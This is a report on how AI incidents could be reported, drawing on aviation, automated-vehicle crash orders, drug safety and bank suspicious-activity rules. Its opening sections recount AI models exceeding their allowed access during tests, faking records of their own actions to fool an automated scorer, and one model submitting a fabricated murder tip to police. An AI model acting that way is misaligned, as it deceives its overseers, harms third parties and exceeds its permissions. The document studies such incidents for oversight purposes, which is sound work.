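Under its terms, the review also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the models would have done worse in other circumstances. An expert would want to know all of this before judging whether the breach showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The reviewers also could not run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, which is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

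### A false tip to the police

A much simpler incident took longer to come to light. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used its form to send the police a made-up tip, written as if by a possible witness. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a basic software flaw on a server or got around a restriction on paid data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and called the real-world impact minimal.

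During a test run by Anthropic, an AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police. The police received it that day but did not know a machine had written it. The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator. Because Anthropic ran the test, it was in a position to trace the tip to its model. Police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Difficult causal analysis can explain little of that delay, because reading the model's record once would have shown what it submitted.

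What contributed to the incident is more arguable. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". One more instruction might have prevented the tip. But a person given the same instructions would still have known not to invent evidence about a murder, so the gap doesn't fully explain what the model did. The harm can fairly be called "minimal", but that is weak evidence of what a similar model might do with a form that people act on.

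Anthropic had already had trouble finding a more serious set of incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases. The company disclosed three on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what each model read, wrote and did. That search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for outside scrutiny by METR. They contained a fourth case, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe.

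Those four cases also had more than one kind of cause. An outside partner built the tests, and a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet while Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. A firm in a hurry might have stopped at that explanation, which is true. Anthropic also identified two faults in the models, a tendency to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. METR's separate investigation was initially set to last eight weeks, with an option to extend, compared with the six days that Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI.

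Better monitoring can alert people to a possible incident sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model unexpectedly gaining internet access, blocks the action and alerts a human. Investigators would still have to work out how much of the blame belongs to the model and how much to the people who set up the test.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

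In lawsuits over suicides that followed long conversations with a chatbot, both sides usually have a record of what the chatbot wrote, but they disagree about whether its messages changed what happened.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion-chatbot service Character.AI, in October 2024, eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle her case and several others. No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

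Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about suicide over several months. His parents, Matthew and Maria, found the conversations after his death and sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while he was alive. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It pointed to risk factors that predated his use of the product and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month, four of them over suicides. As of early 2026, none of these cases had produced a verdict on causation.

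A developer can rerun the chatbot, but that won't show whether the person would have been harmed without it. California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, even if it wasn't the only cause. To decide that, they have to weigh the transcript against medical history, family circumstances and testimony, much of which the developer doesn't have and may have no right to see.

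Comparison data would help only a little. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that large, some people would die whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have helped keep others alive. A higher death rate among heavy users wouldn't prove that the chatbot caused the deaths, because people in distress may be more likely to confide in one. Drug regulators have long had the same difficulty judging whether a drug caused a patient's death.

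### Why deception is hard to establish

Whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported depended on whether it counted as deception, the only category in the state laws that doesn't require harm. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the breach might qualify. The models had bypassed restrictions and tried to finish their developer's test with stolen information. This may have been deception, but they might equally have used every available means to solve a task without trying to hide anything. Both explanations can fit the same actions, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the models were trying to do.

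In the outside review's dataset, at least 20% of the models' running copies, or agents, showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had successfully faked. This is strong evidence of attempted deception, but its target is open to argument. In the cases the reviewers saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer and did not mention deceiving humans. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. The better view is that this was still deception "against" the developer, since the developer relies on the score, but that isn't obvious. A lawyer could argue that faking records for a check that never happened doesn't count.

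The most direct evidence of a model's aims is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Ezell and colleagues warn that this text doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* recounts that in one of the Anthropic incidents, the model Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. The model may have been honestly mistaken, since its instructions told it that it was in a simulation, or it may have held the belief because it was a convenient reason to carry on. Anthropic calls the pattern "biased reasoning". In the OpenAI case, the written reasoning was probably more informative, because the agents discussed their cheating openly and showed no interest in disguising their thoughts.

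Altered records make later findings less certain. The faked entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones. They also had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of words long, so they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the reviewers were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

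Besides deception, the state laws require a material increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet for the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They object that it requires conclusions that often depend on the information reporting is meant to produce. The objection is a good one. A developer can say within days that a model falsified records, but any conclusion about a future catastrophe is a forecast, and two competent experts with the same transcripts may never agree on it.

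### Harms that no single case shows

Some harms can't be found in any one transcript. If an AI system rejects a qualified job applicant, the rejection may be biased, or it may be an ordinary error of the kind any recruiter makes. To find evidence of bias, investigators have to look for a pattern across many applicants.

Suppose a screening system passes 30% of applicants from one group and 27% of equally qualified applicants from another. A standard statistical test needs about 3,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. An employer that receives 100 from each group every week would need about eight months to reach that number, and an employer with 50 vacancies a year might never detect the gap. The system's supplier could collect enough data sooner by pooling results from many employers, but it may not know which group each applicant belongs to.

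The gap alone wouldn't prove that the system caused it, because real applicants differ in ways that the data may not record. Resubmitting the same applications with only the indication of group changed is faster and more convincing. It directly tests whether an applicant's group changes the outcome, and a firm with access to the system could do it in a day. The long delay comes from waiting for the pattern to emerge by itself, and a firm has little reason to run the test until someone suspects bias.

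Complaints can reveal other thinly spread harms, but they help little here, because a rejected applicant sees one rejection and has nothing to compare it with. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count a harm that one model spreads across many people or many separate deployments. The date of such a harm is just as uncertain. In the example, the biased screening began in week 1 and the evidence became reasonably clear around week 35, but no distinct event marked either date.

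## Reporting on occurrence: aviation and automated vehicles

A crash or an engine fire has a date, a place and often witnesses, unlike the slow harm of a biased screening system. Aviation regulators therefore list the events that an operator must report and leave the cause for later, so a dispute about the cause can't delay the first report.

### What an aircraft operator must report

The US rule, section 830.5 of eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), requires an aircraft operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". The duty covers accidents, which involve death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. It also covers listed serious incidents even if nobody is hurt, including a fire in flight, a failure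 of the flight controls, a pilot too ill to fly, and an airliner landing on a taxiway.

Suppose both engines of an airliner lose power for several minutes. The cause could be birds, contaminated fuel, bad maintenance or a pilot's mistake, and investigators may need a year to determine which. The operator has to notify the NTSB anyway, because a sustained loss of power in two engines is on the agency's list of reportable events.

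Operators still have to make some judgements, mostly about how severe the effects were. Damage to other people's property counts if repairs would cost more than $25,000. Serious injuries include those that require more than 48 hours in hospital, starting within seven days of the injury. If a passenger walks off a bumpy flight and goes into hospital on day 6, the event could therefore become an accident on day 8.

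A few entries depend on cause or belief. A propeller blade that breaks off isn't reportable if contact with the ground was the only cause. An overdue aircraft is reportable once it is "believed to have been involved in an accident". This exception is sensible because there may be no witnesses.

The international definitions come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the accident-investigation standards of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO. Malta's accident investigation body, BAAI, reproduces them in *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*. The definition of an accident excludes injuries from natural causes, such as a passenger's fatal heart attack. A serious incident is one in which an accident nearly occurred and, according to a note, differs from an accident "only in the result". The definition of an *investigation* includes determining causes, but the general test for an accident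 does not.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) gives pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain other staff 72 hours to report a listed occurrence after becoming aware of it. Their employer then has 72 hours from its own awareness to tell the national authority, so a report that passes through both steps can take six days. EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?* explains that the list is in a separate implementing regulation. Because the clock starts at awareness, this is partly a discovery trigger, but a pilot only has to be aware of smoke in the cockpit, not of what caused it.

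### Who works out the cause

Annex 13 requires each state to have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), gives the timetable for Annex 13 reports, shown below with the US and EU deadlines.

| What is due | Who provides it | When |
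|---|---|---|
| First notice, US | Operator | Immediately |
| Written accident report, US | Operator | Within 10 days of the accident |
| First report, EU | Staff member, then employer | 72 hours from awareness for each |
| Analysis where it identifies a safety risk, EU | Employer | Preliminary results within 30 days of the first report; final results, in principle, within three months |
| Preliminary factual report, Annex 13 | State investigator | Within 30 days, if the event draws heightened public attention |
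| Final report, including causes, Annex 13 | State investigator | Within 12 months if possible |

European airlines analyse their own occurrences, but the results are due later and can't delay the first report. After a major accident, the official account of the cause comes from investigators who did not fly, build or regulate the aircraft. The Hugging Face breach had no equivalent investigation, since OpenAI and the outside reviewers agreed on the reviewers' questions together. US aircraft manufacturers must also report certain defects once they have determined that the defects exist.

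Investigators can determine the cause later only if the evidence survives. Under the US rule, an operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recordings and its own internal memoranda about the event until the NTSB takes custody or releases them. A similar duty would require AI developers to suspend routine deletion of logs.

### Protection from blame

The person who has to report may be the one who made the mistake. Under the EU regulation, employers generally may not punish staff for what they report. Member states also may not bring proceedings over unintended breaches of the law that they learned of only through a report, although national criminal law can override this. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk.

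This protection fits well with an occurrence trigger. A pilot who lands on a taxiway can report that fact without first deciding whether she was at fault. She also has less to lose than under the punitive systems that Wei and Heim found discourage reporting. It is hard to measure how many reports the protection adds, because nobody can count the mistakes staff would otherwise have kept quiet about. The protection doesn't excuse a failure to report, since member states must set penalties for breaking the reporting rules.

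### The 30-second test for automated vehicles

The closest existing AI example is the Standing General Order issued by the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Since 2021, it has required named companies to report crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving systems. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi.

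NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has been in force since 16 June 2025. A crash on a public road may be reportable if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. This applies regardless of who was at fault. For example, the company must report if a drunk driver runs into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and a passenger goes to hospital.

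NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the 30-second period allows for the possibility that a system might hand control back to the driver just before an impact, and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on during that period counts as engagement.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
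|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage above $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the following month |

The five days are calendar days and run from when the company receives notice. Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to file an update on the tenth day, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Now they update a five-day report only when important details change, by the 15th of the month after they learn of the change. In May 2026 NHTSA declined an industry request for five business days and left the order unchanged, though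 it plans to turn the order into a regulation.

"Notice" includes vehicle data, press stories, customer complaints and lawsuits, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". NHTSA counts unverified claims because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh, and checking every claim first would delay them.

The order does contain a causal test for a vehicle that touched nothing. Such a vehicle is involved in a crash if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to somebody else's collision, perhaps by braking suddenly. The word "alleged" keeps this test quick, because a company that receives an accusation has to report the crash whether or not it agrees.

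### What the crash reports can show

NHTSA uses the reports to decide what to investigate. In October 2024, they led the agency to open an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system. NHTSA suspected that the software failed to detect when poor visibility had degraded its performance and to warn the driver (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency closed that inquiry 17 months later. If Tesla had been required to report each crash only after such a fault was established, NHTSA might have had no cluster of crashes to investigate.

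The reports can't show which company's vehicles are safer because they don't include total mileage. Suppose company A has 50 crashes in 50 million miles and company B has 10 in 2 million. B's crash rate is five times as high, but B appears to have the better record because it reports fewer crashes. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning system and says it isn't meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. A report that a system was engaged also doesn't prove that the system caused the crash. Companies have confused the two kinds of technology in past reports, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the data.

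Differences in how companies learn of crashes also distort the figures. A 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office warns that a severe crash can destroy a Tesla's data link, and then the company's automated reporting system receives nothing. Tesla might then learn of some of the worst crashes from a lawyer or a newspaper, which would start the five-day clock later than the car's own data would have.

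### Cruise: on time but incomplete

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), with its one-day deadline, was in force at the time. Cruise filed a report the next day but left the dragging out of both that report and the ten-day update. Yet a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash.

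California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. That November it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

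The trigger itself worked, since the 30-second test required Cruise to report within a day and it did. Under a fault-based rule, Cruise could have argued that it had nothing to report because the other driver caused the collision. The problem was the report's content. A short first notice can leave out the cause, but it has to include every significant thing the firm already knows the system did.

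### Tesla: late reports and the meaning of notice

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into numerous crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes, many of them in a single batch. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

*Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter NHTSA sent in September, lists about 120 reports that may have been late. It also raises allegations that Tesla never reported some crashes described in customers' claims. In a revised letter in October, NHTSA asked how Tesla treats complaints and lawsuits that its own vehicle data don't support. Under the order, an unverified allegation is enough to require a report, so a lack of supporting data doesn't excuse a failure to report.

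NHTSA also asked Tesla for the date it first received notice of each crash and, for crashes found through an internal data review, the date the first employee was told. These dates could be months apart. If a car sends crash data to Tesla's servers in March but a software fault keeps anyone from seeing it until July, Tesla can argue that it had no notice until July. NHTSA has the better argument, since the order defines notice as information received "in any form" and specifically includes vehicle reports. But even a trigger that avoids arguments about what caused a crash can leave room for arguments about when the company knew of it.

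The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, so one report filed 90 days late could cost about $2.5 million. Penalties for 120 such reports would total about $301 million, but a related series of violations is capped at roughly $139 million. Cruise's settlement suggests that actual penalties can be far lower. The inquiry was still open in January 2026, when Tesla complained to NHTSA about having to answer several investigations at once, according to Electrek. There is no public record of a finding or penalty.

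### The limits of a list

Regulators have to write a list of reportable events before they know everything that can go wrong. In July 2026, federal officials urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance could cause a patient's death without hitting anything, and because that isn't a "crash", the order doesn't require a report. NHTSA can still investigate such events, but it has to learn of them some other way.

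The order also leaves out near misses. NHTSA refused to add them in 2026 because of the extra work for companies. Aviation's list is better here because many of its entries are events that could have ended in an accident but didn't.

A broad list has the opposite problem of collecting events that the system had no part in causing. Reporting takes modest effort for crashes. NHTSA expects about 9,600 submissions a year, including updates, and estimates two hours of work for each. Even so, the agency dropped many minor collisions in the 2025 amendment because it had found them less useful for its investigations. Its estimate of the total burden fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Sorting irrelevant reports would be harder if each one described several days of an AI agent's work.

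Lists also need regular revision. The NTSB has amended section 830.5 four times since 1988, most recently in 2015. That pace may suit aircraft, whose main failure modes are well understood, but a list for AI agents would probably need revising every year.

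## Reporting on suspicion: medicines and suspicious bank transactions

Medicines regulators can't rely on a fixed list of events as aviation regulators do. A new drug may harm people in ways that nobody predicted, and most of the harms it could cause, such as strokes and liver failure, also happen to people who never took it. If a 70-year-old patient has a stroke after taking a pill, the stroke alone doesn't show whether the pill caused it.

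Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm, relies on suspicion. Manufacturers report individual cases while the cause is still unknown. They and the regulators look for the cause afterwards, often by comparing many cases. Banks report possible money laundering in a similar way.

### Four facts and a date

The international standard for drugs already on sale comes from ICH, a body in which regulators and manufacturers agree common rules. The European version, EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect on 18 March 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the same guideline that month as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026). A valid case report needs only four things:

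- an adverse event, meaning any harmful medical occurrence in a patient who took the medicine
- a suspect medicine
- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable person who reported the event

None of these is a finding about cause. "Identifiable" means only that a real person exists, so a patient's age or sex is enough. A report that "a few patients fell ill" isn't a valid case, and neither is a complaint from a social media username with no other details. The company has to try to obtain whatever is missing.

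Day zero is the date when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has enough information to see that a case meets the four criteria. An urgent report is due as soon as possible and no later than 15 calendar days after day zero.

Suppose a nurse tells a sales representative on 1 June that a 60-year-old woman taking the company's drug is in hospital with liver failure. Day zero is 1 June, even if the representative doesn't tell the safety department until 5 June, and the report is due by 16 June. A biopsy result that arrives on 3 July starts a new 15-day period for a follow-up report, due by 18 July, but doesn't change the original deadline.

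The US rule, *§ 314.80 Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the Code of Federal Regulations, counts the 15 days "from initial receipt of the information". It applies to serious events that are unexpected, meaning that the drug's label doesn't mention them. EU law applies the 15 days to all serious suspected reactions, expected or not. Serious events include deaths, hospital admissions, lasting disabilities and birth defects. A company can usually tell whether an event meets these thresholds by reading the report and the label, which takes far less time than finding the cause.

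Under the guideline, if a patient posts the necessary details on a website that the company runs, day zero is the day of the post, whether or not an employee has seen it. This is a form of constructive knowledge. The company has no general duty to search other people's websites. A similar rule for AI would start the clock when a user submitted a complaint through the developer's own feedback form, so a developer couldn't gain time by leaving complaints unread.

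Unlike the reports that California's and New York's AI laws require, US drug reports must include the date the company received the information as well as the date of the event.

### Suspected by default

When a doctor or patient contacts a company without being asked, the guideline treats the report as implying a suspected causal link, even if the person says the cause is unknown or doesn't mention it.

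The presumption makes sense because people rarely write to a manufacturer about an illness unless they wonder whether its product was responsible. It also prevents a long argument before the first report. In the liver failure case, the company may think the patient's drinking is a better explanation. It can say so in the report, but it can't withhold the report for that reason. Under the US rule, reporting isn't an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company can still deny that it did.

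The presumption doesn't apply when the company sought the information. If it follows 10,000 patients in a study, it will hear about heart attacks, broken legs and cancers that would have happened anyway. The international guideline calls for a report only if either the person reporting or the company sees at least a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible, so the company can't overrule a doctor who suspects the drug. The US rule for such studies gives companies more discretion, because a 15-day report is due only if the company itself concludes that there is a reasonable possibility.

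AI developers also receive both kinds of information. A hospital's complaint that a model recommended a dangerous dose resembles an unsolicited drug report, while an automated classifier that scans millions of conversations resembles a study. Treating each of the classifier's alerts as a suspected incident would overwhelm a regulator with reports.

A suspicion trigger still depends on someone noticing the harm. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94% for adverse drug reactions. People would probably report an even smaller share of harms like biased screening, which cannot be detected from a single case.

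### Judging the cause afterwards

Assessors look at the individual case after a report is submitted. EMA's guideline includes questions about whether the timing fits, whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, and whether something else could explain the illness. US reports also record whether the patient improved after stopping the drug and whether the problem returned after restarting it.

Assessors can turn the answers into a score with a widely used scale that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. The liver failure patient would get 2 points because her illness began after she took the drug, 1 because she improved after stopping it, and 1 because blood tests confirmed the damage. If doctors ruled out other causes, she would get 2 more, for a total of 6, which counts as a "probable" reaction. If they found viral hepatitis instead, she would lose a point, for a total of 3, which counts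 as only "possible". Scoring makes assessments more consistent, but it can't prove what would have happened without the drug.

Regulators also compare reports across many patients, using a method called disproportionality analysis. It tests whether a particular reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | All reports |
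|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,500 | 497,500 | 500,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the first drug's share divided by the share for all the others:

(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (2,500 ÷ 500,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

If drug X's reports had followed the general pattern, about five would have mentioned liver failure, but 30 did. One common screening rule flags a drug and reaction when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation. Drug X and liver failure would easily qualify. The result is called a safety signal and gives the regulator a reason to investigate.

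The ratio depends on what people choose to report, so it does not mean that drug X makes liver failure six times as likely. If a television programme about a lawsuit prompted 60 more reports of old liver failure cases, the ratio would rise to 17 without anybody else falling ill. If 2,000 patients instead reported a mild rash, the ratio would fall to 2, although the drug would still be just as dangerous to the liver. Large numbers of unimportant reports can therefore hide an important signal.

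The database also doesn't show how many people took each drug, just as NHTSA's crash reports leave out total mileage. *Safety Profile of the Trastuzumab-Based ADCs*, a study of a group of cancer drugs, warns that without this number the analysis can identify a signal but can't measure the risk or establish a cause.

Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a rise in reports could reflect greater danger, wider use of AI or more press attention. Disproportionality analysis avoids part of this problem because it compares shares of reports, which doesn't require data on how many people use each model. It could show, for example, that reports about one model mention unauthorised file deletion far more often than reports about other models.

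That comparison would require a regulator to pool reports about many developers' models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no reporting obligation that required this. The survey included the EU but not the United States or China.

### Too many reports from cancer trials

Drug companies have a narrower duty in clinical trials than for unsolicited reports about drugs already on sale. *§ 312.32 IND safety reporting* in the Code of Federal Regulations also counts an event as adverse whether or not it is related to the drug. But the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, must send an urgent report only if the event is serious, unexpected and *suspected*. "Suspected" means that some evidence supports a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. The 15-day period starts when the sponsor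 determines that the information qualifies, according to LegalFix's copy of the rule.

The standard is higher because the patients are often very ill. If a patient in a trial for advanced lung cancer dies, the cancer may well be the cause. The FDA considers most single events impossible to interpret on their own and wants sponsors to compare rates across groups of patients. It makes exceptions for conditions that drugs are known to cause, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction.

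Sponsors have nevertheless sent far more reports than the FDA wants. In 2010 the agency issued a rule clarifying the definitions to reduce the number. *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (Jarow, Casak, Chuk and colleagues, 2016) found that the FDA's cancer and blood disease office received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year between 2006 and 2014. The number per drug under study rose slightly after the new rule.

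The team also judged whether each report in a random sample of 160 from 2015 was informative, and only 22 (14%) were. Mezher (2016), in *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*, reports that 38 met all three criteria, but 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients, such as complications of their disease. Mezher also reports that more than half of the uninformative reports concerned side effects that the sponsor had already listed. Meredith Chuk, one of the FDA researchers, said that sponsors often gave no judgement about causation, according to Oncology Practice Management's *FDA Perspective on Safety Reporting of Serious Adverse Events* (2017).

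The sample was small, so the true share of informative reports could plausibly have been from about 9% to 20%. The sample also came from one office, whose staff took part in the audit. Neither limitation changes the conclusion much, since even at 20%, four reports in five would have been of little use.

Chuk said this volume made valid safety signals harder to detect and took up the time of researchers, ethics boards and the FDA. Jarow complained that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often, according to Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says*. The researchers blamed fear of liability, differences between countries' rules, and uncertainty about when a pattern across patients becomes reportable.

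The FDA responded by sending individual sponsors examples of their uninformative reports. Chuk said that companies that had invested in following the 2010 rule had cut their reports drastically, so the problem was at least partly fixable. The agency also kept revising its advice, and FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025) announced final guidance in December 2025, 15 years after the rule. According to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary from a professional association for research quality staff, the guidance still aims to reduce over-reporting.

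The trial rule has a determination trigger, so this audit isn't evidence against suspicion triggers. The rule requires evidence of a causal link, and the deadline doesn't start until the sponsor has made its own determination. Sponsors over-reported anyway, because failing to file a report could harm them far more than filing an unnecessary one. For the same reason, a legislature that chose a determination trigger for AI might not get the fewer, better reports it hoped for.

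### Suspicious bank transactions

The federal regulation *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires US banks to send the Treasury suspicious activity reports. The duty generally applies to transactions of $5,000 or more if the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" money laundering or certain other illegal activity, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use. "Has reason to suspect" is an objective test, like New York's belief trigger, so a bank can't avoid the duty by ignoring obvious warning signs.

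The bank doesn't have to establish that a crime took place. If a café that normally deposits $3,000 a week deposits $60,000 in cash and can't explain it, the bank should report the transaction and leave the police to find out where the money came from.

A bank must report a suspicious transaction within 30 days of its "initial detection" of facts that may justify a report. If it can't identify a suspect by then, it may take another 30 days to do so, but it can't delay the report beyond 60 days in total.

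Under the examiners' manual's interpretation of "initial detection", the period starts when the bank, after a review, knows or has reason to suspect that the activity is reportable. A flag from the bank's software does not start the period, because many flagged payments turn out to be innocent. Suppose the software flags the café's deposit on 1 March and an analyst finds grounds for suspicion on 20 April. The report is due on 20 May, whereas it would be due on 31 March if the flag started the period. The manual calls for a prompt review but sets no fixed number of days for it.

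Financial institutions of all kinds filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. Many people in banking believe that a large share are defensive, filed mainly to protect the bank from criticism. In October 2024 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, fined TD Bank $1.3 billion, partly for failing to report suspicious transactions, but banks face no comparable penalty for reporting too many.

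The economist Előd Takáts modelled this problem in a 2007 paper for the International Monetary Fund. In his model, high fines for missed cases push banks to report transactions that are less and less suspicious, until the reports no longer help investigators choose what to pursue. He proposed lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

Evidence of how much filing is wasted is weaker. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, the median bank that kept track received follow-up questions from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. But the institute wants lighter rules, and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72% said they had used reports filed under the bank secrecy laws in investigations between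 2015 and 2018, though that figure includes use of routine reports of large cash transactions. Both findings could be true, since a database can be useful even if most of its entries never help an investigation.

In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators issued guidance to reduce unnecessary work. They told banks that a cash transaction isn't suspicious merely because it is near the $10,000 threshold for routine reports. They also said banks don't have to document each decision not to file, or conduct a separate review after every report to see whether the activity has continued. The guidance didn't change the legal standard or the 30-day filing deadline.

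### How sure, and from when?

A suspicion rule sets both how sure a firm must be before an event becomes reportable and when the deadline starts. A legislature could decide the two separately.

| Rule | How sure the firm must be | When the deadline starts |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs on sale, unsolicited report | Suspicion, presumed from the report | When the company has the minimum information |
| US clinical trials | Reasonable possibility, with some evidence | When the sponsor determines that the case qualifies |
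| US bank transactions | Reason to suspect | When the bank's review gives it reason to suspect |

The standard of proof mainly affects how many events firms must report, while when the clock starts mainly affects how soon the regulator hears about them. A later start can reduce the number of reports a little if firms use the extra time to rule out false alarms, but it also delays every genuine report. A narrower threshold or a requirement for some evidence of causation reduces the number of reports more directly.

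The bank rule shows that a low standard doesn't guarantee an early report. A bank needs only suspicion, but it can take weeks to decide whether it has any. The drug rule avoids this delay for unsolicited reports because the company doesn't have to form a suspicion of its own. An AI law could do the same by letting a credible outside complaint start the clock if it includes a short list of minimum facts.

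### AI rules that already use suspicion

A few AI rules already require reporting on suspicion. Under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a suspected causal link to a death is enough to require a report. The other clear examples come from financial regulators and apply to firms that use or encounter AI, not to model developers.

South Korea's 2026 AI guidelines for the financial sector call on firms to report immediately when an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk "has occurred or may occur". Schwab and colleagues note that concern about a future incident is therefore enough to trigger a report, without further judgement by the firm. Suppose a broker notices that its trading agent and several competitors' agents, all built on the same model, briefly sold the same shares at once. Prices recover and nobody loses much. The broker should still report if it thinks a larger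 episode could follow. However, the guidelines are voluntary and set no fixed deadline or penalty for not reporting.

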